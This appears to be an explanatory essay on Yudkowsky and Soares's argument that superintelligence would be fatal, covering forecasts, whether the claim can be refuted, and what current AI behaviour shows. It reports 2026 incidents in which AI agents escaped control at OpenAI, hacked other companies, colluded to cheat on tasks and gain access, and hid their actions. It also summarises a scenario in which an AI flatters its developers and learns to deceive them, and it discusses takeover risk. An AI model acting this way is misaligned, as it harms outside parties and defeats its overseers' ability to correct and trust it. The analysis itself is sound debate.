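Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue mainly about the risk if superintelligence is built. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current training methods would give a superintelligence goals nobody chose, and that humanity would almost certainly not survive it, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), gives a similar argument as a list of premises: AI will not stop at human ability, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building such a system would be lethally dangerous.

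Bensinger and colleagues give only a loose timeline. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. They are more definite about what happens after AI reaches human level. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to progress from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go is a fast example, and when the AI Futures Project looked at how long AI had taken to cross the human range in other skills, it estimated a slower takeoff than it had previously.

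On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* explains why the book gives no date by distinguishing "easy calls" from "hard calls". In 1939, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first test was six years away. Yudkowsky had made the same point earlier with a joke, quoted in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody would know when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. The website also notes that forecasts have been unstable, with the community estimate for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moving from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023.

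Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk of catastrophe close to 100% if superintelligence is built in any year when methods still resemble today's. On this view, a later arrival date would delay the deaths but barely make them less likely. A delay could still change the outcome, because better methods or an international ban might come first.

On a podcast in October 2026, Soares put the chance "that we don't have a decade" at more than 50%. He compared his confidence to watching someone play chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, when he is sure who will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate. He also said the outcome was not inevitable. If his conditional risk is close to 100%, his figure for the decade is almost entirely a forecast that someone will build superintelligence before a ban or a solution to alignment arrives, so someone could accept everything he says about alignment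 and still reject that figure.

The case for drastic action now needs at least a loose forecast, like the one in *The Problem*. According to the website, nobody may know superintelligence is close until it is too late to respond, so "humanity should react soon". That is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but how much to give up for safety still depends on rough probabilities. Someone who saw a 2% chance of superintelligence by 2050 could sensibly do much less than someone who saw a 50% chance by 2030.

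Reviewers also found gaps in the book's argument about conditional risk. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, wrote that the book does not fully explain its premises. A review in Lawfare listed as open questions how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

### Could any evidence refute it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence but is not. They also argue that developers have made AI safer from one generation to the next, and that its failures so far look human rather than alien.

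The essay's title names the more general objection, which is that missed dates cannot disprove the claim that superintelligence will be fatal whenever someone builds it. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that disproves only the forecast that it would arrive by then. If the claim about fatality is true, nobody will survive to confirm it.

One reply is that the catastrophe claim depends on premises about alignment, so it should be tested by looking for evidence about those premises in weaker systems, not by whether forecast dates were missed. The misalignment premise would look weaker if developers could reliably predict how a model will behave in new situations, find and remove unintended goals, and get better at both as models improved. Evidence that models hid their aims or became harder to correct would strengthen it.

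Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point to evidence of the second kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They describe how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Soares told the podcast that the attack on Hugging Face gave him hope because it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knew, causing lasting harm.

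These incidents can support the theory only if their absence would have counted against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods will fail to align superintelligence. They also think a summer like that of 2026 had an 80% chance if the methods will fail and a 40% chance if they will work. The incidents then raise their estimate to 67%, while a quiet summer would have lowered it to 25%. Someone who would have dismissed a quiet summer because a weak AI has little to gain by rebelling cannot give the incidents this much weight.

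Tests on weaker systems also have a limit. Developers can learn from failures as long as they remain in control. If the first misaligned superintelligence takes over, nobody gets a second attempt, and success with many earlier models does not guarantee success with that one. The claim is therefore hard to test fully in advance, although people can still gather evidence for and against it. This difficulty is a reason for people on both sides to be less certain than the book's title.

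### Whether good behaviour now predicts good behaviour later

Patel identifies another important disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, over how well AIs would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and how much it matters that today's AIs "by and large, seem to be pretty nice". Erdil's essay with Barnett and Besiroglu treats the record of existing AI as important evidence. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo led, shows how that record might mislead. The AI in the story starts by flattering people because training rewards answers that sound good. It then develops drives of its own, which its developers notice but only partly remove, and finally learns to deceive them.

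The disagreement depends on why today's AIs behave well. If training has made them care about people, similar training may do the same for more capable models. If they behave well because graders reward the appearance of good behaviour, or because they could gain little by behaving badly, they may stop once they are powerful. Both explanations predict polite answers to ordinary questions, but they differ more when an AI works for a long time without close supervision and could gain something by breaking the rules.

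The Hugging Face attack happened in conditions of that kind. Gioino reports that about 700 agents took part and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. An AI that automates research would also work for long stretches with little supervision, so how it behaves then is better evidence about the danger than how it behaves in conversation. The attack does not show that the agents wished people harm. Breaking into a computer to do better on a test is a fault that developers may be able to fix, but Erdil and Kokotajlo do not yet have the data to settle whether such fixes would still work on a superintelligence.

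People who hold the same conclusion for years may also have failed to update. Mowshowitz noted that Christiano's picture had changed little since 2016 apart from the dates, and calls the dangers in it "all very classic". Perhaps the argument was right all along and only the timing was unknown. But the systems Christiano now worries about barely existed in 2016. Since then, researchers have built AIs that follow instructions and discuss ethics sensibly, and have also seen AI agents cheat and hide it. This evidence points in both directions, so a careful forecaster could have weighed it all and kept much the same view.

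Christiano's published probabilities let readers check roughly how his view of the danger changed. The AI Futures Project has published old and new values for doubling times, required horizons and coding uplift, but no comparable values for the chance of misalignment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its members weighed the new evidence about alignment and found that it balanced out, or simply kept their original view.
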